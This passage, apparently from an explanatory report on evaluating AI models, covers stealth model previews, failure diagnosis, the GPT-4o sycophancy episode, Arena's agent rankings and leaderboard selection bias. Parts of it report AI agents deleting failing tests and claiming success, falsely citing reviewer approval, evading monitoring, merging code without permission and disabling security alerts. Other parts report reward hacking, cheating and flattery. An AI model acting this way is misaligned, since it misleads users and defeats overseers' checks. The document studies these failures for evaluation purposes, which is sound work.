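Giving every model the same tasks prevents one from scoring higher because its tasks were easier, but the ten tasks may still happen to suit Ox Alpha better than its rivals. Running each task four times gives a more precise measure of how a model does on those ten, but only more tasks can show how it does on software work in general. Ox Alpha's interval of 49 to 94 percent includes both rivals' scores, so the first run gave no good reason to think it was better than either.

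Free access made the larger tests cheaper. The Terminal-Bench run alone used nearly 900 million tokens. At the $1 per million that Z.ai charged for GLM-5 input, these would have cost about $900, ignoring any discount for repeated text and the higher price of output. Few volunteers would spend that much on a model that had been unknown a week earlier.

### Telling a fault in the model from a fault in the connection

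Serafim Batzoglou, a researcher, tried Ox Alpha on INDUCTION, a test of abstract reasoning. It did worse than GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro and only slightly better than Gemini 3.7 Flash. He needed 551 calls to get 87 usable results, because many calls returned an empty answer or an error. He couldn't tell whether the model or the connection through OpenRouter caused the failures.

GeekPark argues that whether the server or the model caused the empty answers hardly matters to users, who need a service that works. It matters a great deal to the developer, because a faulty server and a model that stops halfway through a puzzle need different repairs. The cause also affects the score. If empty answers were more common on hard puzzles, the 87 usable results came mostly from easier ones and made Ox Alpha look better than it was.

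OpenRouter's own figures are inconclusive. Over one three-day period, OpenRouter showed Ox Alpha as available 99.95 percent of the time. At a failure rate of 0.05 percent, Batzoglou would have expected less than one failure in 551 calls. However, he may have tested on a worse day, and a gateway could count an empty answer as a successful delivery. Only one provider hosted the model, so OpenRouter could not send failed requests to another.

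A tester can separate the two causes with a few checks:

1. **Save the full reply to every call.** An error code such as 429, which means too many requests, comes from the service and shows nothing about the model's ability. An empty answer with thousands of output tokens on the bill suggests that the model spent its whole allowance on hidden reasoning.
2. **Raise the limit on output.** If the empty answers disappear, the tester had set the limit too low.
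3. **Repeat the failed prompts at other times of day.** Failures that keep happening on the same prompts suggest a fault in the model. If they cluster in the same hours, whatever the prompt, the servers were probably overloaded.
4. **Mix in very easy prompts.** If a request to add two and two fails as often as a hard puzzle, the difficulty of the puzzle isn't the cause.
5. **Send the same prompts to a well-known model through the same gateway.** If that model fails as well, the gateway or the tester's own software is a likely cause. If it doesn't, the fault could still lie in the stealth model's servers.
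6. **Reach the same model by another route.** During the preview, a tester could have compared OpenRouter with OpenCode. Since 26 August anyone with enough computing power can also run the released weights on their own machines, with no gateway involved.

The last check, rerunning prompts on the released weights, is the strongest, though the released model may differ slightly from the one in the preview. Batzoglou's prompts would be good ones to try first. If the released model also returns empty answers to them, the connection wasn't the main problem.

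Before starting, the tester should also decide what to do with failed calls. In *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE*, a test of another model, entrpi retried requests that the service had refused because of heavy traffic, without restarting the task. The time spent waiting didn't count towards the model's limit of 90 minutes per task. The Terminal-Bench test of Ox Alpha left out two tasks because of faults in the test machines, and the omission was reported.

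It's best to publish two scores when models often return empty answers. Suppose a model returns nothing on 20 of 100 tasks and solves 50 of the other 80. It has solved 62.5 percent of the tasks it answered and 50 percent of all tasks. The first score is closer to the model's ability if the connection caused the empty answers, and the second is fairer if the model caused them. Publishing both lets readers see how much the score depends on the cause.

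### What users could not know about their code

A programmer who tries a stealth model through a coding tool may send far more text than they type. OpenRouter describes Claude Code as a tool that reads a user's "entire codebase". A short request to fix a bug can therefore expose private code, and sometimes passwords left in files.

People who sent their files to Ox Alpha didn't know for six days that Z.ai was receiving them, so a company that would have refused to send its code to Z.ai couldn't make that decision. This mattered to American companies because in January 2025 the US Commerce Department had put Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. According to SiliconANGLE, the department accused the companies it listed of advancing China's military modernisation.

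Users still don't know where the code went. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that, according to Z.ai, Chinese-made chips handled all requests during the test, but a data centre outside China could use the same chips.

They also had conflicting information about how long the provider would keep their text and what it could do with it.

| Source of the statement | Does the provider keep prompts and answers? | Can it train on them? |
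|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's listing for Ox Alpha | Yes, with no time limit given | No |
| OpenRouter's general terms, version of 14 September 2026 | Yes, in full, if the listing announces training; otherwise unclear | Only if the listing announces it |
| OpenCode | No | It would have nothing to train on |

OpenRouter has set different conditions for different stealth models. It told Quasar Alpha's users that it and the developer would study their logs, and it warned Cypher Alpha's users that the model's creator might train on theirs.

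The general terms in August, as SiliconANGLE described them, covered training, evaluation and improvement, but the listing for Ox Alpha ruled out training. A specific promise would normally count for more than a general one, and the September terms support that reading because they make training depend on the listing. But they came out after the Ox Alpha preview had ended, so they can't show what users agreed to at the time.

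Read literally, the September terms also don't specify what the provider of a model like Ox Alpha may do with the text it keeps. The Ox Alpha listing refers users to these general terms for every use other than training, but the terms explicitly permit a provider to evaluate and improve a model with users' text only if the listing announces training. OpenRouter gets a permanent licence to store and use the text to run and improve its service, and users can't revoke it.

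The difference between OpenRouter's statement and OpenCode's is harder to explain. Both could be true if Z.ai kept requests that came through OpenRouter and deleted those that came through OpenCode. Users had no way to check this themselves, and they couldn't ask the provider because neither service named it during the preview.

The scrambled ID gives users only limited protection. OpenRouter's contracts forbid providers to work out who a user is, but code often includes its authors' names and email addresses, so a provider might learn a user's identity without trying. OpenRouter also makes users responsible for having permission to share everything they submit, and bans them from submitting health and financial information. An employee who uses a coding tool on the company's code would usually need the employer's consent.

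Users also may not publish "confidential technical information regarding the performance" of a stealth model. The agreement doesn't specify whether ordinary test scores are confidential. If they are, publishing results like those of Davis and Batzoglou would break the current rules, and the public would lose its main source of independent information about these models. OpenRouter could fix this by stating that users may publish their own test results.

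### What Z.ai learned

Z.ai said in a blog post that it had released the system anonymously to test it and collect feedback before the wider launch, according to NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved*. Nothing public shows that the preview improved the model. NDTV Profit mentions no faults that users found or changes that Z.ai made as a result, and the company's announcement on X, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), says only that it had previewed the model as Ox Alpha.

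Six days would have been enough to fix overloaded servers, adjust default settings or rewrite an error message, but probably not to collect examples of a weakness in the model, retrain it and check that the retraining hadn't damaged anything else. If Z.ai learned of such weaknesses, the fixes would more likely appear in its next model.

What Z.ai could learn also depended on which data statement was accurate. If OpenCode's users left no records, Z.ai could measure how its servers handled their traffic and read their public posts, but it couldn't go back to a failed session to see where the model went wrong. It could do that only with sessions from OpenRouter.

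Outsiders can partly check whether the model changed. Anyone who saved Ox Alpha's answers can send the same prompts to GLM-5.3-Flash several times each, with the same settings, and compare the results. If the old failures are rarer across many different prompts, Z.ai probably changed something between the preview and the release, but the comparison wouldn't show whether users' feedback was the reason.

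## From lost comparisons to diagnosed failures

When a model loses a battle, its developer learns that one person preferred another answer to one prompt. That person may have spotted a mistake or just liked the other answer's tone. The developer has to find out which, then reproduce the fault under conditions it controls.

In an invented example, a developer has tested an unreleased model called Tern in 3,000 battles on a voting site, and Tern has lost 1,250 of them.

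### Sorting the losses

The developer collects every lost battle with its prompt, both answers and the opponent's name. It keeps the wins and ties too, because it needs to know whether a fault is more common in the losses. Then it assigns each battle to one task type.

| Task type (invented figures) | Battles | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 900 | 360 | 40% |
| Writing | 800 | 320 | 40% |
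| General questions | 1,000 | 390 | 39% |
| Reformatting lists and tables | 300 | 180 | 60% |

The margin of error on the last figure is about 6 percentage points, so luck can't explain the gap. Tern's opponents may have been stronger in the reformatting battles, so the developer checks that first. If they weren't, the developer has found that Tern is weak at reformatting but still doesn't know what goes wrong.

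The next step is to separate errors from matters of taste. An error is something a reviewer can demonstrate, for example by checking the answer against the prompt or running the code. Two reviewers read all 300 reformatting battles with the votes hidden, so that they don't look harder for faults in the answers that lost.

| Main fault in Tern's answer (invented figures) | Battles lost | Battles won or tied |
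|---|---|---|
| Items missing from the list | 63 | 12 |
| Another demonstrable error | 45 | 20 |
| No error found | 72 | 88 |

Tern lost 63 of the 75 battles in which it left items out (84 percent) and 52 percent of the rest. If the developer repaired this fault and those 75 battles then went like the others, Tern would lose 39 of them. It would still lose 52 percent of its reformatting battles, far more than in other task types, so the other errors need their own investigation. The 72 losses without an error probably reflect voters' taste in things such as layout. The developer may decide to follow that taste, but it can't check that decision against an answer key.

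In 12 battles, the voters didn't mark Tern down for the missing items, so a developer that read only its losses could overlook about a quarter of such errors. Real voters can miss more than that, as Jung and colleagues found with mathematical answers.

Software can do some of the reading if it has something to check against. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize downloaded the logs of every public puzzle game the two models had played and wrote a strategy for each game to serve as the correct answer. It then had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and grouped the failures that recurred across games.

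Without a reference answer, an AI reviewer has to rely on its own preferences. Arena reports that AI judges prefer their own answers 70 percent more often than people do. A developer that uses its own model to decide which losses were deserved may therefore excuse too many of them.

### Reproducing a fault and estimating its rate

The developer now tries to make Tern leave items out again. It sends each of the 75 prompts to the same version of the model ten times, with the same system prompt, tools, output limit and randomness setting as on the voting site. Lowering the randomness would make the runs easier to compare, but it could hide a fault that users see. Items are missing in 520 of the 750 runs, or 69 percent. If the fault had never returned, the developer would have checked the connection next, since a gateway can also cut answers short.

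Then the developer changes one thing at a time. When it shortens the lists to fewer than 40 items, Tern leaves nothing out in 200 runs, so the failure rate on short lists is probably below 1.5 percent. Tern omits items from long lists just as often when asked to copy them instead of sorting them. The developer can now describe the failure mode: when Tern rewrites a list of 40 items or more, it often leaves some out without telling the user.

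Failures are harder to reproduce in an agent, a model that uses tools to do a job in many steps, because each step can change the files that the next one depends on. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* addresses this by having a second language model simulate the tools, using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original session. The agent can then take different steps than it did originally and still get plausible replies. But if the replies contradict each other, the agent may detect that it is in a test and behave differently.

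The 69 percent rate overestimates how often Tern fails on long lists, because the developer chose prompts on which Tern had already failed once. A fair estimate requires new prompts. Tern omits items from 220 of 400 new long lists, a rate of 55 percent with a margin of error of about 5 points.

The developer also needs to know how often people make such requests. If its records show one such request in 500 conversations, the fault affects 0.002 × 0.55 = 0.0011 of all conversations, or about one in 900. At a million conversations a day, that means 1,100 incomplete lists daily. The harm depends on what the lists are for. Leaving a name off a guest list is a nuisance, but a patient could be injured if a drug is missing from their medication list.

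### Fixing it without breaking something else

Before changing the model, the developer builds a repeatable test from 300 lists of 40 to 400 items and a program that passes an answer only if every item appears exactly once. Tern passes on 135 of the lists. The developer also runs the program on some correct answers written by people, to check that it doesn't reject them over a harmless difference such as a capital letter. It withholds half of the lists from the staff who will make the repair, so that they can't tailor the repair to those lists.

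OpenAI does much the same. When it finds a failure mode, it often builds a fixed set of tasks with defined criteria, then runs the set on later models to see whether the failure has returned.

Suppose Tern's developers notice that many of its training examples cut long lists short with "and so on". To test whether these examples contribute to Tern's failures, they retrain one copy without them and another without the same number of examples picked at random. The first copy improves, passing on 146 of the 150 lists they had kept back. If the second copy does not improve, the shortened lists were probably a cause.

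Another round of voting could not have confirmed the repair. The repair would prevent about 24 losses in 3,000 battles, which would raise the model's rating by at most 6 points, and a rating based on 3,000 votes has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Votes helped the developer find the fault, but the developer needs its own test to confirm that the fault is gone.

Finally, the developer reruns all its other tests on the repaired model. The old version kept to the requested length in 480 of 500 short summaries, but the new one does so in only 440. Training Tern not to leave things out has made it worse at keeping summaries to length, which requires leaving things out. The developer adds examples of good summaries, retrains the model and runs all the tests again.

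It has to do this on the exact version it plans to release, because changes that pass their tests separately can still cause trouble together, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

That month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please at the expense of honesty or good advice is called sycophancy.

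According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before launch.

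| Check before launch | What OpenAI saw | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed collections of prompts | Generally good results | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version | The measurements didn't show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy |

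OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding back the update. It launched the update because trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the people who had talked to the model.

It isn't clear why the testers didn't identify the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, claims they were told to focus on tone and style. OpenAI says only that some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style, so they may have chosen that focus themselves.

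OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained about the flattery, and by Sunday, about three days after the first users received the update, OpenAI had realized that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The new version had been released, so people knew they were using ChatGPT and could talk to it about their own lives for days. In Arena's blind comparisons, a voter usually sees a short exchange next to a rival's answer, where a little flattery may look friendly.

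The trial before launch was more like blind voting than the release was. In such trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage, and which of two answers users prefer. The trial gave OpenAI a reason to launch, so more evidence of the same kind might only have made the company more confident.

The release also reached far more people. OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one user in 100,000 complained in public, that audience would produce 5,000 complaints, while a trial with 100,000 people would produce about one.

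### Whether the public finds faults sooner

The GPT-4o case only partly supports the claim that public exposure finds failures sooner. Users made the problem obvious within days, after it had got past OpenAI's own checks. But some of OpenAI's testers had sensed it before launch. The company would probably have saved more time by asking those testers what felt wrong than by collecting more votes.

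OpenAI's response used both routes. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also planned, in some cases, an optional "alpha" phase for interested users to comment on a model before release.

Other evidence supports using outside testers, but not specifically the general public. OpenAI and Anthropic have run their own safety tests on each other's leading public models, and Anthropic said it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. *Agents of Chaos* documents eleven cases from two weeks in which twenty AI researchers used and attacked agents that could run commands. The cases include destructive actions and the disclosure of sensitive information. Small groups of specialists can evidently find serious failures quickly when they look for them.

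A developer can also use software to search for failures. OpenAI runs what it calls auditor agents, which use a large amount of computing power to try to provoke misbehaviour in a model. An auditor changes the task, observes the response and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. OpenAI says it does this partly because some failures are too rare to turn up in ordinary use, or too serious to wait for.

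Internal tests can also mislead. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure, and found that they obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This somewhat surprised the company, since one would expect a model to behave better when it detects a test. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they overstated failure rates.

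None of these cases compares how quickly the two routes find failures in the same model. A developer could test this by giving the same version to an internal team and a public preview on the same day, and keeping each group's reports from the other. It would log the date of each report and have reviewers who don't know the source decide whether the report describes a genuine failure. It would also need to record the hours each group spent, because a thousand visitors who find a fault before five employees do may have spent many more hours in total.

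The result would probably depend on the kind of failure. Staff can quickly expose a common fault once they have thought of it, but visitors are more likely to find faults that nobody at the company has imagined, as long as they can recognise them.

### What voters reward and what they can't see

Sycophancy is hard for voters to detect because it is pleasant. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. A developer that looks for faults only in lost comparisons may therefore never find sycophancy, because sycophantic answers tend to win.

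Surge AI claims more broadly that the quickest ways to climb a leaderboard are longer answers, heavy formatting, emojis and flattery, and that "nobody's fact-checking". The company sells human evaluation, so it has an interest in the matter. Its claim about fact-checking is also overstated, since the voters studied by Jung and colleagues usually chose the correct answer when only one was correct.

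Arena corrects its ratings for length and formatting, but that doesn't help when two answers look alike and one contains a false statement. In July 2026 it added a leaderboard that ranks models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by voters' preferences.

Some failures are invisible even to a careful user. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one, the agent had to update a set of software tests. It could not get one test to work, so it deleted that test and then reported, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests. Its reasoning recorded the deletion, but the quoted part of its summary listed only the successes, so a user who read that and saw no errors would have had good reason to be satisfied.

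Zhang found severe cases of overstated success in about 2 percent of sessions. Agents evaded monitoring in a similar share. Some merged changes into the main version of the code without permission, and others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. *Agents of Chaos* also describes agents that reported a job as finished when the state of the computer showed that it was not.

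As with GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, someone has to check what the agent did, whereas a voter compares only what two models wrote.

### Agent Mode

In June 2026 Arena introduced Agent Mode, in which a model works on a whole job instead of answering a single prompt. The model can search the web, write files and run commands in bash, a program that carries out typed instructions. Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5 percent, followed by research at 10.8 percent. Sessions averaged about 16 tool calls, and a coding session produced roughly 1,000 lines of code, which few users would check in full.

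Arena (2026) reports that it ranked models at the launch by assigning one to each session at random and using five signals to measure how the session went. It didn't ask people to choose between two agents.

| Signal at launch | What counted in the model's favour |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task was approval |
| Praise and complaint | Messages of praise outnumbered complaints |
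| Steerability | The user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | The agent needed few further commands to recover from its own error |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never called a tool that didn't exist |

Without random assignment, users would pick models to suit their tasks. If people with the hardest tasks chose the strongest model, its success rate would fall. Random assignment gives each model a similar mix of tasks over many sessions, so Arena can attribute a consistent difference in results to the model.

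For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse a model does than a baseline, usually the average of all the models with equal weight:

effect of a model = its average result − the baseline average

For example, if three models succeed in 70, 60 and 50 percent of tasks, the baseline is 60 and their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. Arena gives recent sessions more weight in the averages so that the ranking stays current as new models arrive. It computes the effects separately for each signal, then averages them into an overall score.

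The overall score can hide where a model is strong. On 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, 107 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, Fable was only 4 points ahead of Opus and 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, so most of its overall lead must have come from the other signals, which were praise, steerability and reliability with bash commands. A rival developer trying to catch up would need to know this before deciding what to work on.

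Three of the five signals at launch depended on the user's reaction. If an agent falsely claimed to have finished a job and the user believed it, the session could count as a success on all three. The other two, bash errors and calls to tools that don't exist, came from the computer's responses, but an agent could delete a test without triggering either.

Arena had already noted in its June description that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete. It calls this problem "bluffing", but had not yet made it one of the signals.

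### The Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index of October 2026 is a separate ranking based on about 90,000 Agent Mode sessions with 27 models. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Deleting files without permission is an unauthorised action, and claiming to have run a check that was never run is deceptive completion. False attribution presumably covers cases such as an agent crediting someone with an approval they never gave.

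GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Arena warned that even the best models still failed in ways that mattered. A high rank on this index doesn't imply a high rank for ability. For example, the best-placed version of GPT-6.1 Sol was 13th in the Coding Index of 22 November.

The changelog doesn't say who or what decides that an agent has misbehaved. At ten minutes per session, reading 90,000 sessions would take people 15,000 hours, so software probably does most of it. Zhang's study gives a clearer idea of how such a judge can work. The instructions published with *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* tell the judge to begin by collecting every claim the agent made to the user, including those in its notes on code changes. They describe three kinds of overstatement:

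- The agent could not verify something, for instance because it never ran the test, but reported it as working.
- The tools returned errors or timeouts that the agent left out of its summary.
- The agent claimed to have done work that the record shows it did not do.

This is more objective than choosing the better of two essays, because a judge can usually find the answer in the record. Judging whether an action was authorised is harder. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user had told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts. A judge has to decide what the user meant, and reasonable people might disagree about a less extreme case.

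Even a good judge will raise many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose agents misbehave in 200 of 10,000 sessions, and the judge catches 90 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the other 9,800. It will flag 180 real failures and 98 false ones, so about a third of the flagged sessions will be false alarms. A developer should have people check a sample of the flagged sessions before it repairs anything.

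The number of sessions also limits which failures the index can use to rank models. Divided equally among 27 models, 90,000 sessions come to about 3,300 each. For a failure that happens in 2 percent of sessions, the margin of error is about half a percentage point, which is small enough to distinguish a 2 percent failure rate from a 3 percent one. A failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions would appear only about three times per model, too few for a ranking.

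Two other tests produced very different results for Grok. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built CheatBench to measure how often models take improper shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 78 percent for Grok (version not named) and 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task as intended. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results of 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5.

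These results can be consistent with Arena's. CheatBench and Gray Swan test whether a model takes a shortcut to a better score. A request to build a website rarely comes with an answer key that the agent could find, so a model with a strong tendency to cheat may have little chance to show it in Agent Mode. Arena's three signals also don't include reward hacking, although it can involve deceptive completion. A company that wants an agent for everyday office work would learn more from Arena's figures. If it plans to reward agents for reaching a target, such as closing support tickets, CheatBench and Gray Swan are more relevant.

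Ordinary use also changes as Arena adds features. On 27 October, Arena let users connect Agent Mode to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. With that access, an agent that exceeds its instructions can delete a user's email or send a message in their name. The first index was published before then, so its sessions can't show how often agents would misuse the new access.

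## Testing many variants and publishing one score

After a round of repairs, a developer often has several candidate versions of its model. It can test them all on Arena and release the one that voters like most. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but the winner's test score will tend to be too high, because the developer chose that variant for its score, which was partly luck. Testing N variants and publishing only the highest score is called best-of-N selection.

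### How luck inflates the highest score

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants. With about 1,000 votes each, their ratings have a standard error of 11 points, which is the typical size of an error due to chance. Across all the variants, these errors average out to about zero, but the highest rating is too high by two standard errors on average, or 22 points. If a rival tests an equally good model once, the developer's top-scoring variant will appear 22 points ahead on average. A reader would conclude that people prefer it to the rival's model in 53 percent of battles, when the true figure is 50 percent.

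A small gain is almost certain. If one rating has probability F of falling below some level, all N ratings fall below it with probability F^N. A single variant has an 84 percent chance of scoring less than 11 points too high. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.84^27, or about 1 percent, so the highest score has about a 99 percent chance of being at least 11 points too high.

Publishing only the highest score also makes the margin of error misleading. A 95 percent interval around a single rating contains the true value 95 times in 100, but an interval of the same width around the highest of 27 ratings contains it only about half the time (0.975^27 is 0.505).

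| Equally good variants tested | Average excess, 1,000 votes each | Average excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Most of the excess comes from the first 10 variants. Going from 1 variant to 10 adds 17 points, while going from 10 to 27 adds only 5.

Votes cast after the choice don't have this problem, because the variant's earlier luck doesn't affect new voters. If Arena keeps the 1,000 test votes and adds 1,000 fresh ones, the average excess falls from 22 points to 11. After 9,000 fresh votes, it is about 2. Discarding the test votes removes the excess immediately but widens the margin of error. With 2,000 fresh votes, the margin is ±15 points without the test votes and ±12 with them.

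### When the variants really differ

Real variants are rarely equal. Suppose their true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points. Luck adds to the variation, so the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or 22.8 points. The highest of 27 ratings will be about 46 points above the average. Real differences account for 400/521 of the variance, or 77 percent, so on average 35 of the 46 points are real and 11 are luck.

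| Highest of 27 variants, compared with the average variant | Equal variants | Variants that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in the test | 22 points | 46 points |
| Part due to luck | 22 | 11 |
| Lead after many fresh votes | 0 | 35 |

Collecting new votes on this variant would remove the 11 points but not the 35, because the new voters also prefer it. If the developer releases that exact variant, it can honestly claim the 35 points.

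A variant's higher score shows only that Arena's visitors like it more. If the 27 variants differ mainly in how long or how friendly their answers are, the developer has found the style those visitors prefer. Testing many variants also makes the comparison with rivals less even. A company that submitted one model may have had a better variant that it never tested, so part of the gap in rank comes from how much each company tested.

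### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta's head of generative AI gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version reached second place, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

The model Meta tested on Arena was different from the one people could download. On 8 April Arena said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark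 rankings* noted that it was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

The fall of 30 places looks worse than it was, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. The Decoder also pointed out that older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people used every day. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the model 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release on an index that combines many tests, so Arena's voters may have liked it less than its abilities warranted.

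Meta's mistake was to advertise one model with another model's score. The gap between the two models' scores was too large to be explained by luck, and more votes on the experimental version would only have confirmed that people liked it. Meta included the words "experimental chat version", but few readers would have understood that they could not download the model in second place. Arena was also at fault for listing a model that the public could not get, and it promised to tighten its rules.

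### Counting the private variants

At the end of April 2025, Shivalika Singh of Cohere Labs and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, arguing that Maverick was part of a wider problem. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which develops AI models that compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that the study grew out of Cohere's own experience. In November 2024, the company asked Arena why its Aya Expanse model seemed to be shown so rarely, and learned in those discussions that some developers were privately testing several variants. Other researchers came from universities and from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit whose models are also on the leaderboard. These interests are relevant to judging the paper, but others can check much of its evidence.

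The study covers about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues had to look for them on the site. Between January and March 2025 they ran a program that entered 5,864 battles, asked both models who had made them, and voted for a tie. On the main text leaderboard they found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. On the leaderboard for questions about images, a smaller search found 16 more from Meta. They found none from academic laboratories.

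Asking a model who made it is an imperfect method. Arena had some test models of its own on the site that passed prompts to other companies' models, and several of these test models answered that they were ChatGPT. Two of Meta's 27 variants were identified from a single reply each, but most of the others were identified from many, and dropping the two would hardly change the finding.

The purpose of the 27 variants is less clear. Llama 4 came in more than one size, so Meta may have been choosing among, say, 15 candidates for one model and 12 for another. The luck in any one published score would then be smaller than if Meta had picked the best of 27. The model Meta released was not the experimental Maverick that took second place, although the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 variants "before making one model public at the second position".

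Companies were probably testing many variants before the search began. On 14 November 2024 an experimental Gemini model took first place on Arena. A version of GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model retook first place the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that Google could not have built a new model in a week and must have had several in testing. This is plausible, but the timing doesn't show how many models Google was testing.

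### The simulation and the live test

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer testing variants with an average rating of 1,200 and recorded the highest score among them. Testing 20 variants raised that score by about 50 points. The paper's summary of findings still gives an earlier figure of about 100 points for 10 variants.

Both figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ from each other. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires ratings with a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points, and real differences between the variants would account for the rest. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of 65 points, which seems too much for versions of one model that are all nearly ready for release.

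The team also tested two pairs of Cohere's own models on the live site in March 2025.

| Models tested | Ratings | Difference and its 95% margin | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1,052 and 1,069 | 17 ± 30 | 4 |
| Two variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1,059 and 1,097 | 38 ± 34 | 9 |

The difference between the identical copies is due to chance, and two equally good models with this many votes will often differ by as much. A developer that published only the higher score would still have gained four places without having a better model. The second pair probably differed in quality, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The paper describes these two scores as the "extreme ends" of those the models obtained, which suggests that the 38-point figure may itself have been selected.

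### Who gets the data

Each battle also gives a developer a real user's prompt, so a developer with more models on the site collects more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of the data from the number of battles its models appeared in. OpenAI had 20.4 percent and Google 19.2 percent. Together, 83 open-weight models had 29.7 percent, and 41 fully open-source models had 8.9 percent.

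Because every prompt goes to two models, a large company could see a greater share of the prompts than these figures suggest. If OpenAI's models were rarely paired with each other, its 20.4 percent of all appearances would mean it received about 40 percent of the prompts.

Testing more private variants gives a company a larger share of the site's prompts. Cohere received 5.9 percent of prompts when it had one variant on the site and 19.4 percent when it had three. Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On 31 January 2025, two unreleased Google models appeared in 34 and 24 percent of the battles that the researchers sampled. The highest daily figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3 percent. The daily samples usually contained only about 150 battles, but chance can't explain a tenfold gap.

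A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. The makers of models hosted by someone else often had to ask Arena for a 20 percent sample or rely on what Arena had published.

To test how useful Arena data is for training, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model. All three had the same amount of training, but Arena data made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of it. The team then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

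| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while knowledge didn't improve. This is good evidence that training on Arena prompts helps a model with other Arena prompts. It's weaker evidence about live ratings, because the votes came from a single AI judge, which may favour a style that Arena data teaches. The rise would equal about 200 rating points against that opponent, but the study doesn't show a gain like that on the site itself.

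The data helps partly because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 percent turned up again word for word in January. Even without training on the prompts, a company can use them to decide how much mathematics or Russian to include in its training data.

### Models that left the site

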